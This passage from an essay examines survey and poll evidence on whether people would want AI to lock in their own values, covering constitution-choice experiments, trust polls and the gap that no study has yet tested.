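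Participants had no power to make the rules permanent either. OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected others, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec an "evolving document". People who are content to advise on rules that a company can revise might be much more demanding about permanent rules.

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) showed 51 people two "constitutions", each a list of ten principles for an AI to follow. Participants chose which one they preferred personally and which one should govern AI behaviour for the American population. The same constitution won both times, with 41 votes for personal use and 40 for the population.

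Their reasons changed more than their votes:

| Reason mentioned | Personal choice | Choice for the population |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 19 | 18 |
| Fairness | 7 | 13 |
| Ethics | 6 | 9 |
| Safety | 5 | 8 |
| Tone | 9 | 5 |

People seem to think more about fairness and less about tone when they choose for others, although the numbers are tiny. Participants chose between a constitution that put more emphasis on ethics and safety and one that put more on style and direct answers. This choice did not set their deepest beliefs against those of their fellow citizens, so we can't conclude that they want the same values for themselves and for everyone else.

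The question about governing AI behaviour was also about the rules an AI follows, not about AI governing people. If the woman dislikes a shared chatbot's rules, she can argue with it, ignore it or use another one. Her neighbour would have none of these options if the woman's machine controlled every clinic.

Some survey questions ask whether chatbots should reflect a country's perspective, but their wording can distort the answers. *DeliberationBench* (2026) includes an item about drawing on the views of organisations in the user's country, "regardless of their human rights records or treatment of marginalized groups". Someone who wants chatbots to respect local values might still oppose that statement because she doesn't want them to consult groups that persecute minorities.

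### Trusting AI to decide

Polls about trust suggest that most Americans would be reluctant to let AI make moral decisions. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2. It found that 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. A larger share, 47%, trusted it at least a fair amount to provide accurate information.

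In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Some of them may think highly of AI, while others may just think less of politicians. Participants strongly preferred AI that helped them understand issues and make their own choices, so those who agreed that AI could decide better did not necessarily want it to decide for them.

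Neither question specified whose values the AI would follow. The woman might distrust an AI that makes ethical decisions because she fears its makers are pro-choice, but feel differently about one she had instructed herself. Her answer to YouGov would count as distrust of AI in general, and we would learn little from it about her attitude to an AI that followed her instructions.

### The choice that researchers have not offered

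Nobody appears to have run an experiment on locking in one's own values through AI. The 2022 abortion question comes close, but respondents said only whether a procedure still made good policy when it produced a result they opposed. They didn't say whether they would overrule that result if they could, let alone prevent anyone from ever reaching it again. A politician can accept losing an election and still want a guarantee that his party will never lose another.

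The procedures in the 2022 surveys also produced ordinary policies, which a later vote or debate could presumably change. A respondent could have accepted a pro-choice result because she hoped to reverse it. If the wise future society's decision had been permanent, her approval might have fallen much further.

*AGI and Lock-in* points out that a procedure could be made permanent too. An AI could protect elections forever without deciding what the voters chose, and the 2022 results give some reason to think many people would prefer this to having their opponents' values enforced. But respondents never had to choose between such an AI and one that enforced their own values, so the woman could have approved of democracy, debate and long thought in the survey and still switched on her machine.
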